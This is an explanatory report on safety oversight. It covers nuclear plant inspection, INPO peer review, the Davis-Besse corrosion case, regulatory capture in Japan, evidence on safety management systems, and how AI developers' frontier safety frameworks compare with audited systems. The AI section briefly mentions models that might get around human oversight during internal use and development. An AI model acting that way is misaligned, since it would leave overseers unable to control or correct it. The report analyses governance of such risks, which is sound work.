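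Since April 2000 the NRC has graded its inspection findings by colour. Green means very low importance for safety, and white, yellow and red mean increasing importance. The company also reports figures such as unplanned shutdowns and leaks of cooling water, which the NRC grades the same way. The NRC leaves green findings largely to the company. A white one brings an extra inspection, and worse results bring more inspectors and eventually an order to shut down. This resembles the pyramid of penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that the NRC fixes the steps in advance, so an inspector does not have to argue for each one.

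### Reviews by people from other plants

The companies that run US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident had just told them that obeying government rules would not guarantee safety, and that the industry should also set and police its own standards. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of its own staff and workers from other plants who do the jobs under review. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work and examines how well the company's head office supports the plant. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells the company the grade, but does not publish it.

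INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment. In a closed session at a yearly conference, it shows chief executives a ranking of performers from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Its staff can also go over a plant manager's head to the chief executive. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

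*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) argues that companies accepted this because they had learned from Three Mile Island that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. A careful company therefore had a reason to discipline a careless one. The companies also hoped to avoid stricter government regulation. Ferry companies are in a different position because passengers who stop trusting one company can often sail with another. Unlike shipping's classification societies, INPO also doesn't have to worry that a company will switch to a more lenient auditor.

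Peer pressure has not always been enough on its own. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then successfully pressed the owner to replace the senior managers. The managers could more easily ignore a bad INPO grade while the plant was still making money.

Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), an essay on a social science blog, is more critical of the division of labour. In 1982 the NRC commissioned studies on how to judge a plant's management, but the demand for measurable standards hindered this work, and the industry resisted intrusive inspections of its managers. By the mid-1980s the NRC was deferring to INPO's programmes, which left much of the assessment of management to a private body that keeps its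 grades secret.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster concluded that INPO had been central to making nuclear power much safer, and wanted a similar body for offshore drilling (others have since proposed one for AI developers). INPO probably helped, but it and the resident inspectors reached every plant at about the same time, so there are no plants without them to use as a comparison.

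### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. One of the metal tubes through which control rods enter the lid had cracked, and the leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the water, and it had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that the core would probably have melted if the lining had broken and the backup systems had failed.

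The company and the NRC had received warnings for years. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from 2002, describes them:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured acid deposits lay on the reactor head, and staff could inspect only 50 to 60 per cent of it. | The company left some of the deposits in place. |
| 1998 | Acid corroded three nuts on a valve, one of them completely. | The company gave some staff an hour of training. The NRC cited it for a violation but did not check the corrections afterwards. |
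| November 1998 to May 1999 | Acid clogged the air coolers, and workers cleaned them 17 times. | The company mainly blamed a change to some pipes. It reversed the change, but the coolers needed 11 more cleanings by 2002. |
| 1999 | Rust appeared in air filters. A laboratory thought it came from a very small steam leak. | The company installed more filters. Inspectors noted the problem, but nobody found the source. |
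| April 2000 | About 15 gallons of red-brown deposits had come out around the head. | Workers washed some of it off, and the company restarted the reactor. |
| February 2001 | An NRC team reviewing how the company fixed problems saw a one-line summary of the deposits. | The team chose other problems to examine. |

The company's own auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head in 2000. The auditors had read a report about the cleaning but had not observed the work, inspected the head or watched the videotape, which showed deposits still there afterwards.

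The NRC's senior resident inspector knew about the deposits that spring because he was at the plant every day, but he did not recognise what they meant, investigate them or tell his supervisor. He remembered seeing white crystals, which would have been less worrying than red-brown ones, and expected the company to deal with them because he had reviewed its corrosion programme favourably the year before. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in this kind of corrosion.

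More senior people might not have recognised it either. In 1993 the NRC had accepted the industry's view that workers would notice a leak long before it did serious damage. Many engineers believed that acid would dry on the hot head and do little harm. But tests had shown that a wet leak too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly could still eat away about four inches of steel a year. Some NRC staff knew of these results, but most did not.

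The colour grades would not have helped much. The NRC's leakage indicator turned white at half a gallon a minute. Leakage reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, mainly because of the pipe change, but the indicator did not exist yet. When it was introduced, leakage was between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute, which counted as green. Gilbert and colleagues recommend setting thresholds early enough to leave time to intervene. At Davis-Besse, that would have meant a threshold for clogged filters as well as for the leak rate.

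The NRC inspected Davis-Besse less because it considered the plant a good performer and was busy with three other plants in the region that were in long shutdowns. For about a year from November 1998, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting it, compared with an average of 2,558 for the region's single-reactor plants. Sending inspectors where problems seem worst is reasonable, but a plant that gets fewer inspections will also tend to have fewer findings, which makes its good rating less reliable.

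INPO's grades are confidential, so it is hard to tell whether its reviewers did any better. The NRC task force reported that some third-party reviewers had noticed the history of leaks and the corroded nuts but had not connected these signs.

The task force concluded that the NRC and the company could have prevented the damage. It made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The recommendations included training inspectors in corrosion, following up on problems that companies leave unsolved for years, and checking that companies do what industry groups promise on their behalf. Two years later, GAO thought the NRC still had no plan to get better at spotting early signs of decline, but the NRC disagreed that it needed one. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, could not restart the reactor until March 2004 and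 paid a fine of more than $5 million, according to the NRC.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator persistently serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may hope for a job in the industry, fear the politicians who support it, or depend on companies for information and gradually come to share their assumptions. One decision that favours a company does not prove capture, because a regulator can reasonably take costs into account.

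The hole at Davis-Besse might have been found a few months earlier. In 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in its tubes, and the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then let it run until 16 February 2002. According to ENR, a construction trade magazine, the NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, accepting part of one of the inspector general's five findings and calling the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

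GAO could not determine whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had not properly documented its reasons. GAO's consultants concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk, yet even the NRC's estimate was above the level it normally accepts. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but also with engineers sincerely believing that no tube would break in seven weeks and never considering that the head itself might be corroding. A written explanation at the time would have made it easier to distinguish between these explanations.

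Japan is a clearer case. In August 2002 its nuclear regulator disclosed that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appeared to have falsified inspection records at its plants in 29 cases, some involving cracks in the steel shrouds around reactor cores. The regulator had relied on the company to inspect this equipment and report the results. Two years earlier, Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected equipment at Fukushima Daiichi for a contractor, had told the authorities about a concealed crack. They gave his name to TEPCO and left the company to investigate itself. After the disclosure TEPCO's president resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of the company's reactors were shut down.

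On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the accident resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the regulator had not made TEPCO act. Japanese regulators had also told operators they did not have to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this.

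The commission thought that the operators' greater expertise had helped them dominate the regulator, which also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had stationed inspectors at its nuclear plants since 2000, but they could not make up for the regulator's weakness because officials at headquarters decided how large a tsunami a plant had to withstand.

### What INPO gains and loses by secrecy

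INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely when its reports stay private. An engineer may tell a colleague from another plant that a valve keeps leaking, but hesitate if the remark could end up in a newspaper. INPO defended this principle through nine years of litigation against a group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, and won in 1993.

Because INPO's reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether its reviewers are strict or whether companies act on what they find. Even Rees had to get INPO's documents from a government-owned utility that was subject to freedom-of-information law. The NRC can read the reports at the plants, so someone outside the industry can check them. This is useful as long as the NRC is independent, but it would offer little protection if the regulator were like Japan's.

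A review that the industry commissioned in 1985 recommended publishing the names of excellent plants and of those needing special attention. The companies accepted all of the review's recommendations except this one. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, also wanted INPO or the industry to name persistently poor plants.

INPO could probably publish its grades and still keep the interviews confidential, much as NASA publishes pilots' reports without naming the pilots. Managers might coach their staff more carefully if a bad grade could frighten investors, so the interviews would be somewhat less candid. But managers already have reason to coach their staff, because the grades affect insurance premiums and a chief executive's standing among his peers. Another option is to give a public interest group access to everything the regulator sees, as Ayres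 and Braithwaite proposed.

### Fewer inspections since 2025

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the change to the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and to President Trump's May 2025 order to reform the agency and increase nuclear capacity. In 2025 NRC staff told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples that each procedure allows, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In March 2026 the commissioners approved larger changes, which the NRC expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. NRC staff described these changes as the most substantial since the current system began.

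Each plant keeps two resident inspectors, but they will take over some of the specialists' work. The NRC commissioners dropped five of the residents' procedures and moved the important parts into others. On the commissioners' instructions, teams of engineers will inspect each plant every three years instead of annually. Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* describes a smaller version of the inspection that passed over the deposits at Davis-Besse in 2001. Two inspectors will cover one area, instead of four inspectors covering four. Companies will run their own security drills by 2028 while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

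The NRC's main argument, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), is that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections take a lot of time but find very little. Dropping those could let inspectors focus on more important work, and the FAA's experience at Boeing supports choosing inspections carefully over doing many. But not all of the saved time will go into better inspections. Commissioner Weaver (2026) wrote that the agency was shifting resources from oversight to licensing.

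Another NRC commissioner voted for the changes but cited a warning from Stephen Burns, a former chairman, that the agency should make them carefully. A third commissioner, who also voted in favour, stressed that public trust depends on keeping expert inspectors at the plants.

Davis-Besse is a reason to be careful about dropping inspections that find little. In September 2001 the NRC cancelled its procedure for inspecting plants' protection against boric acid because inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. Less than six months later, workers found the hole. The cancellation did not cause the damage, but the procedure's short record was weak evidence of whether plants were controlling corrosion.

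The evidence for cutting inspections now covers the whole industry over 25 years, so it is better than the earlier evidence for cutting them at one plant with a good reputation. But fewer inspections will probably produce fewer findings whether or not the plants get safer. The NRC could keep the old number of inspection hours at a few randomly chosen plants and see whether inspectors there find problems that inspectors at other plants miss.

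## Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Safety management systems probably reduce everyday injuries, and laws that make factories write plans have reduced some pollution. The evidence does not show whether these systems prevent rare disasters, although shipping and offshore oil have them mainly because of disasters.

Companies with good safety systems differ from other companies in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the system's effect on accidents. A ferry company with careful managers will probably have both a better system and fewer accidents, and the managers may be the reason for both. Random selection deals with this problem because a careful company is as likely to be selected as a careless one. Researchers have used it to study inspections at ordinary workplaces.

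### Random inspections in California

Inspectors usually visit workplaces where they expect problems, such as those that have just had an accident. Inspections may therefore look harmful when researchers compare inspected workplaces with others, because the inspected ones were more dangerous to begin with. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit may make inspections look more effective than they are, because a better year usually follows a very bad one anyway. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that these standard comparisons can be highly inaccurate.

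California's workplace safety agency also inspected some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare the change in injuries at 409 of these workplaces with the change at 409 similar ones in the same industries and regions. For example, if injuries fell from ten a year to eight at the inspected workplaces and from ten to nine at the others, the estimated effect of the inspections would be one injury prevented a year, not two.

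Injuries, measured by workers' compensation claims, fell by 9.5 per cent after a random inspection, and the cost of the claims fell by 26 per cent. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the companies' survival.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the researchers had analysed the inspections much as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor, which appraised the study, was more cautious and rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspection agency drew its random sample, so they built their own comparison group. That group may include workplaces that the agency selected but inspectors chose to skip. Still, injuries had been changing at a similar rate in both groups before the inspections, so a hidden difference between them is unlikely to explain the whole result.

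Later research has found broadly similar results. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined twelve studies, including the Californian one, and estimated that inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injury, with a plausible range of 3 to 43 per cent. The individual results differ far more than chance would explain. The two most recent studies together give an 11 per cent lower risk, which is close to the Californian figure and probably a better guide. The review did not assess the studies for bias, and the one randomised trial in the update found no clear effect on sick leave.

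However, an inspection can prevent injuries without changing how a company manages safety, for example when an inspector makes a factory fit a guard to a saw. One American study in the review found that an inspection at one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. Another found that companies caught breaking the rules in one state later broke them less often there but more often elsewhere. A safety management system is meant in large part to pass lessons from one site to the others, though these companies may not have had formal systems.

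The Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random, and pollution fell, but it tested better audits of the plants' pollution rather than better management inside the plants. Researchers have had to compare places with different laws to learn whether requiring companies to manage their own risks makes a difference.

### States that required plans

In the 1990s, fourteen American states adopted laws requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared these states with states that had no such requirement, using several years of data on just over 31,000 plants.

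Plants required by law to plan reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. This is probably the best evidence that a duty to plan changes what companies do, because the laws left the reductions up to the companies.

The states had chosen to adopt these laws, though, perhaps because their voters cared more about pollution. Plants there may also have faced more pressure from neighbours and customers. Following the same plants over several years controls for permanent differences between states, but it can't rule out other changes at about the time of the new law. The plants also reported their own releases to the federal inventory, so they could lower their totals by leaving out chemicals. Bennear therefore also examined how many chemicals each plant reported.

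*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states started their programmes, together with a 1990 federal law, and also found an effect on toxic releases. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* describes nearly the same data and method, so the two should count as one confirmation.

The effect on accidents could easily be smaller than the effect on pollution. Buying less solvent may save a factory money every year, while a barrier across a ferry's vehicle deck costs money and will probably never be needed.

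### Workplaces with and without a system

A third group of studies looks at safety management systems directly, mostly in ordinary workplaces and with weaker methods. *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) searched the literature for studies of their effects and found 23 relevant articles. Of these, 13 were good enough to use and only one was of high quality.

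The results of the 13 studies were mostly encouraging, and none found that a system made things worse. Studies of systems required by a 1992 Norwegian law and by Canadian provincial rules from the 1970s reported more safety activity and fewer injuries that kept people off work, although some found no effect on injuries. Two studies of voluntary systems reported that insurance premiums fell, by about a quarter in one and about half in the other.

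Robson and her colleagues nevertheless concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against these systems. The one high-quality study was a randomised trial, but it measured only whether workplaces put the system in place, according to the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British body that appraised the review. In an earlier version of the review, *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2005), three of the four studies of voluntary systems each covered a single workplace. The reviewers suspected publication bias. A factory where nothing changed is probably less likely to be written about than one that halved its insurance premium.

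Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, reviewed the evidence again for Australia's transport accident investigators. He started with 2,009 articles and kept 37, of which two were about shipping and none was about railways. Half of the 37 used only questionnaires, often asking the same person about the company's safety system and its safety record. A safety manager with a generally good opinion of his company will rate both highly, so the answers will show a connection between the system and the record even if there is none.

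Two of the better studies, in manufacturing and chemicals, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified system. But companies that are already safe can get certified more easily, and may want a certificate to show to customers. The same problem affects a study of 163 Greek shipping companies cited by IMO's panel. Companies that also held a quality management certificate did better on measures of how well the ISM Code was working, but they may have been better run before they applied.

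The studies also differ on which parts of a system matter. In Thai construction, accident investigation, audits, safety incentives and subcontractor management were associated with fewer accidents. In American manufacturing, the parts that seemed to matter were finding hazards, tracking whether anyone had fixed them, and promoting workers' health. With so many possible components and so few companies in each study, some components will appear to work by chance.

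The brief summary of Thomas's report states that safety management systems do appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but its discussion concludes that even the latest research cannot adequately answer the question. The discussion fits the evidence better, at least for major accidents. For everyday injuries, the studies are weak but mostly suggest a benefit, so a modest benefit is more likely than none.

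There has been plenty of research since then, but much of it is hard to combine. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) describes a search for reviews of workplace safety measures published since 2015. The researchers found 2,147 reviews and could use 53. The studies were difficult to compare because they came from many disciplines and industries and analysed safety measures in very different ways.

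### Why disasters are hard to measure

Only four of the studies Thomas found used objective data, such as accident records, to test systems meant to prevent major accidents. The main reason is that so few major accidents happen.

Suppose a chemical plant without a safety management system has a major explosion once in 1,000 years on average, and a system would halve that risk. If researchers followed 1,000 plants with a system and 1,000 without one for ten years, they should expect about five explosions in the first group and ten in the second. Even if the systems had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that the systems work.

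To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 46,000 plant-years in each group, or 4,600 plants for ten years. Everyday injuries are much easier to study. If a plant has 20 injuries a year, about 75 plants in each group would be enough to detect a fall of just 10 per cent within a year. (Both calculations assume that accidents happen independently, and real studies would need more plants because some are much more dangerous than others.)

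Researchers probably can't avoid this problem by using injuries as a substitute for disasters. An American study that Thomas considers one of the most relevant for transport compared everyday safety records with major accidents in several industries and found no real relationship between them. This finding matters more than the well-known example of BP's refineries because it does not depend on a single company. It also means that evidence from California's workplaces is of very little use for judging the risk of an explosion.

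Economists run into the same difficulty when they try to put a value on safety rules. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, explain how the US Department of Transportation does this for vehicle standards:

Benefits = deaths and injuries in relevant crashes × share the measure would prevent × value of preventing them

For a system that keeps lorries from skidding, analysts can count past crashes and estimate the second number from computer simulations, experiments and crash data. But they can't run a crash test on a safety policy or an airline's safety culture. The formula also starts from the number of past deaths, so it gives little weight to a danger that has not yet killed anyone. A ferry regulator using it before 1987 might have placed little value on a light showing whether the bow doors were shut.

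Another obstacle is how people explain failure. Thomas quotes a 2006 review which found that accidents had fallen less than expected since companies adopted management systems. Most practitioners still thought an "effective" system was the key to prevention, and blamed the disappointing results on companies without one. They may be right, since the fieldwork on ships found many systems that existed mainly on paper. But if people decide a system was ineffective only after an accident, accidents can't be evidence against the claim that effective systems prevent them.

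In a fair test, researchers have to assess the system first and count the accidents later. European researchers tried something close to this in 1996, when they used a standard audit tool to score safety management at sites with major hazards. The scores did not predict which sites had more injuries or leaks. Good management may have made no difference, or the audit tool may have failed to measure it.

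### What ship losses can and cannot show

Defenders of the ISM Code can point to a large fall in ship losses. About thirty years ago the world lost some 200 ships of more than 100 gross tons a year, according to figures from the insurer Allianz that IMO's panel cites. In 2023 it lost 26, the lowest number on record. If the Code caused even a tenth of this fall, it has saved many lives.

But much else changed in those thirty years. Ships got satellite navigation and better weather forecasts. Revised international standards for training seafarers took effect in 1997, and new structural rules for bulk carriers, which had been sinking often, followed in 1999. The count also includes ships that the Code does not cover, such as cargo ships under 500 gross tons. Without separate figures, we cannot tell whether losses fell faster among the ships that had to adopt a safety management system.

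The panel also gives a less favourable series. Reported serious casualties, which include collisions, fires, groundings and engine failures, rose about 6 per cent, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. This isn't strong evidence for critics either. The series starts twelve years after the Code became mandatory for the last group of ships, so it can't be used to compare casualties before and after the Code. If the fleet grew by more than 6 per cent in the same period, the average ship became less likely to have a casualty. The series also counts an engine failure and a fatal fire equally, as one casualty each.

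Better reporting could also raise the official incident count. The Code requires companies to report accidents and hazardous situations within their own systems, and a company that does this well may also report more of them to the authorities. Suppose 4,000 incidents happen in a year and companies report half of them to the authorities, giving an official count of 2,000. If 3,000 happen ten years later and companies report 80 per cent, the count rises to 2,400 even though there were 1,000 fewer incidents.

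The ship managers' association InterManager analysed deaths and accidents connected with falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats between 2013 and 2023 and found no noticeable decline. Reporting is less likely to explain this result, because a death on board is harder to leave unreported than a near miss. The industry has known about these hazards for decades, and nearly every ship has procedures for them. The figures cannot show what would have happened without the Code, but they are a reason to doubt that it is still making crews much safer in these areas.

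A better test would compare ships that the Code covers with ships that it does not. IMO's panel lists one recent comparison of accidents in Korean waters (Mok, D'Agostini and Ryoo, 2023) among the studies that cast doubt on the Code's effectiveness. Ships in one country's waters face more similar weather and traffic, but those under the Code are generally larger and sail internationally, so their accident rates would differ even if the Code had no effect.

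Researchers could also use the Code's phased introduction to test its effect. It applied to passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers from 1998 and to most other cargo ships from 2002, so they could check whether losses fell faster in the first group during those four years. They would have to allow for the new bulk carrier rules, but there were enough losses at the time to make the attempt worthwhile.

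The American offshore rule of 2010 is even harder to evaluate. It applied to every operator, and the government tightened its drilling rules in the same month. If there is no second Deepwater Horizon for twenty years, the explanation could be the management rule, the drilling rules or luck. The average number of deficiencies per audit did fall, but that doesn't show that companies had fewer accidents.

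### Is common sense enough?

Thomas considers the argument that some things don't need a trial. For example, nobody has tested parachutes by comparing how many people survive a fall from an aeroplane with and without one. Thomas thinks accident investigation likewise needs no experiment to justify it, because a company obviously has to find out what caused an accident to prevent it from happening again.

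This is persuasive for some parts of a safety management system. If a ferry can capsize with its doors open, somebody should check that they are shut. But a parachute has one function, and people know what happens without it, whereas Australia's railway regulations list 29 components of a safety management system, including document control and procurement. Common sense is not enough to judge whether a railway with all 29 is safer than one that does ten of them well.

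Adding components to a safety management system could make a company less safe. Thomas points out that companies limit what they spend on safety, so each new component may take time and money from the others. He also expects few managers to risk dropping a component.

Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, is still studying these problems. It began its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* because several recent aviation investigations found significant faults in how companies used their systems. The study is meant to document common deficiencies, which could help airlines correct them, but a list of deficiencies will not show how many accidents the systems prevent.

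Companies could answer some of the smaller questions themselves. A ferry company with forty ships could choose twenty at random, drop the checklists that crews consider useless on those ships, and send observers to see whether officers there check the bow doors more carefully than officers on the other twenty. Within a few months, the company would know whether the extra paperwork was interfering with a check that matters, though not whether dropping it had prevented a capsize.

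## How do AI developers' safety frameworks compare with audited safety management systems?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for preventing rare disasters. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Most airlines and shipping companies adopted safety management systems because they were required to, but AI developers started voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on their frameworks.

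### What the companies have written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists capabilities that call for stronger protection, such as helping people with an undergraduate science degree to make biological or chemical weapons, or doing the work of Anthropic's own researchers. For each, Anthropic describes what it plans to do itself and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

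Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on some that only its staff use. In it, the company's experts describe the tests and safeguards and explain whether they think the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally receive the report after that decision. They must approve it if Anthropic's case for continuing depends largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

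OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves, and sets thresholds called High and Critical. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

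OpenAI's other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, is meant to meet the legal requirements of California and the European Union. It counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe harm, and sorts models into tiers by what they could do on their own or help someone do. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

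Google DeepMind's framework, as the company revised it in September 2025, uses thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff review a safety case before release. The company's AGI Safety Council is responsible for managing the risks, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

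### Element by element

The table compares a typical audited system with Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's governance framework.

| Element | Audited safety management system | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operations that the law covers | Catastrophic risks from released models and some internal ones | Severe harm from released models and, in some cases, internal ones |
| Responsible executive | One accountable executive at an airline; a designated person in shipping | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
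| Risk assessment | A study of the company's own hazards | A Risk Report every three to six months | Tests against risk tiers before release |
| Management of change | In many industries, a risk review before altering equipment, staff or procedures | A new analysis for a significantly more capable model | Lighter tests when a model changes |
| Internal audit | Yearly in shipping | "Regularly" | A yearly assessment of the framework, plus compliance reviews |
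| External audit | By the regulator or another outside body, on a schedule | A yearly review of procedure; a review of substance only in some cases | OpenAI "may" consult outside experts |
| Incident reporting | To managers, and to the authorities after an accident | Staff can report breaches anonymously; the board gets quarterly updates | An incident response plan, with reports to the authorities where the law requires them |
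| Corrective action | Root cause, remedy and deadline | "Appropriate and proportional", with no deadline | Root cause and a longer-term remedy, with no deadline |
| Sanction | Fines, or loss of a certificate or licence | None in the policy | None in the framework |

Ziosi and her colleagues compared five companies' frameworks, including these three, with international standards for risk management. They found that the frameworks often covered incidents and outside testing better than the general standards, which hardly mention them. But the companies often did not explain why they set a threshold where they did, or how they translated test results into the likelihood and severity of harm, both of which an airline typically estimates. Most companies also left unclear whether the people in charge of risk would get enough staff and money. The comparison predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and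 deliberately leaves out standards for whole management systems, so it doesn't cover most of the table.

The scope of a safety framework matters more for AI than for most machines. A ferry is dangerous mainly once it carries passengers, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI's governance framework covers internally used models only when they might get around human oversight. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught that summer's most serious incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is testing models and it wants more access to them, but its argument does not depend on that interest.

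Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than a shipping company's designated person, who can only monitor and report. The officer approves decisions about models, oversees whether the policy gets enough resources, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations. This combination of roles resembles the one at the tanker company where senior managers were also the designated persons. Anthropic partly compensates by letting employees take complaints to other people, including a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

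Management of change is probably the weakest element. Both companies test new models, but neither requires a risk review before reorganising the people who do the testing. In August 2026, there was a dispute over whether OpenAI had made such a change. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains. If there had been a written review of the change, a board member could have read it to settle the matter.

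Anthropic's yearly outside review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Norwegian officials described their audits of passenger boats in much the same way. A company can pass such a review with a thorough report that reaches the wrong conclusion. Anthropic must have outsiders review the substance of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time. It must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. These rules on reviewers are stricter than those in shipping, where the company usually pays a classification society that it already does business with.

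### When the author can change the rule

In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The explanation is reasonable, and few companies publish their own non-conformities, but a ferry company that misses an inspection deadline cannot double the interval in response.

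In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it activated that standard for a new model. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people misusing a model, not an employee stealing it. An auditor arriving in June would have judged the company by the narrower standard.

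The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Until then, Anthropic had a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Now it promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that cross the threshold for automating research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
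- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

A close race against a careless competitor fits neither description, so Anthropic would not have to pause, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite added that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.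 The employee also thought that people had easily come to believe Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice, but expected the net effect to depend on what Anthropic and its competitors did next.

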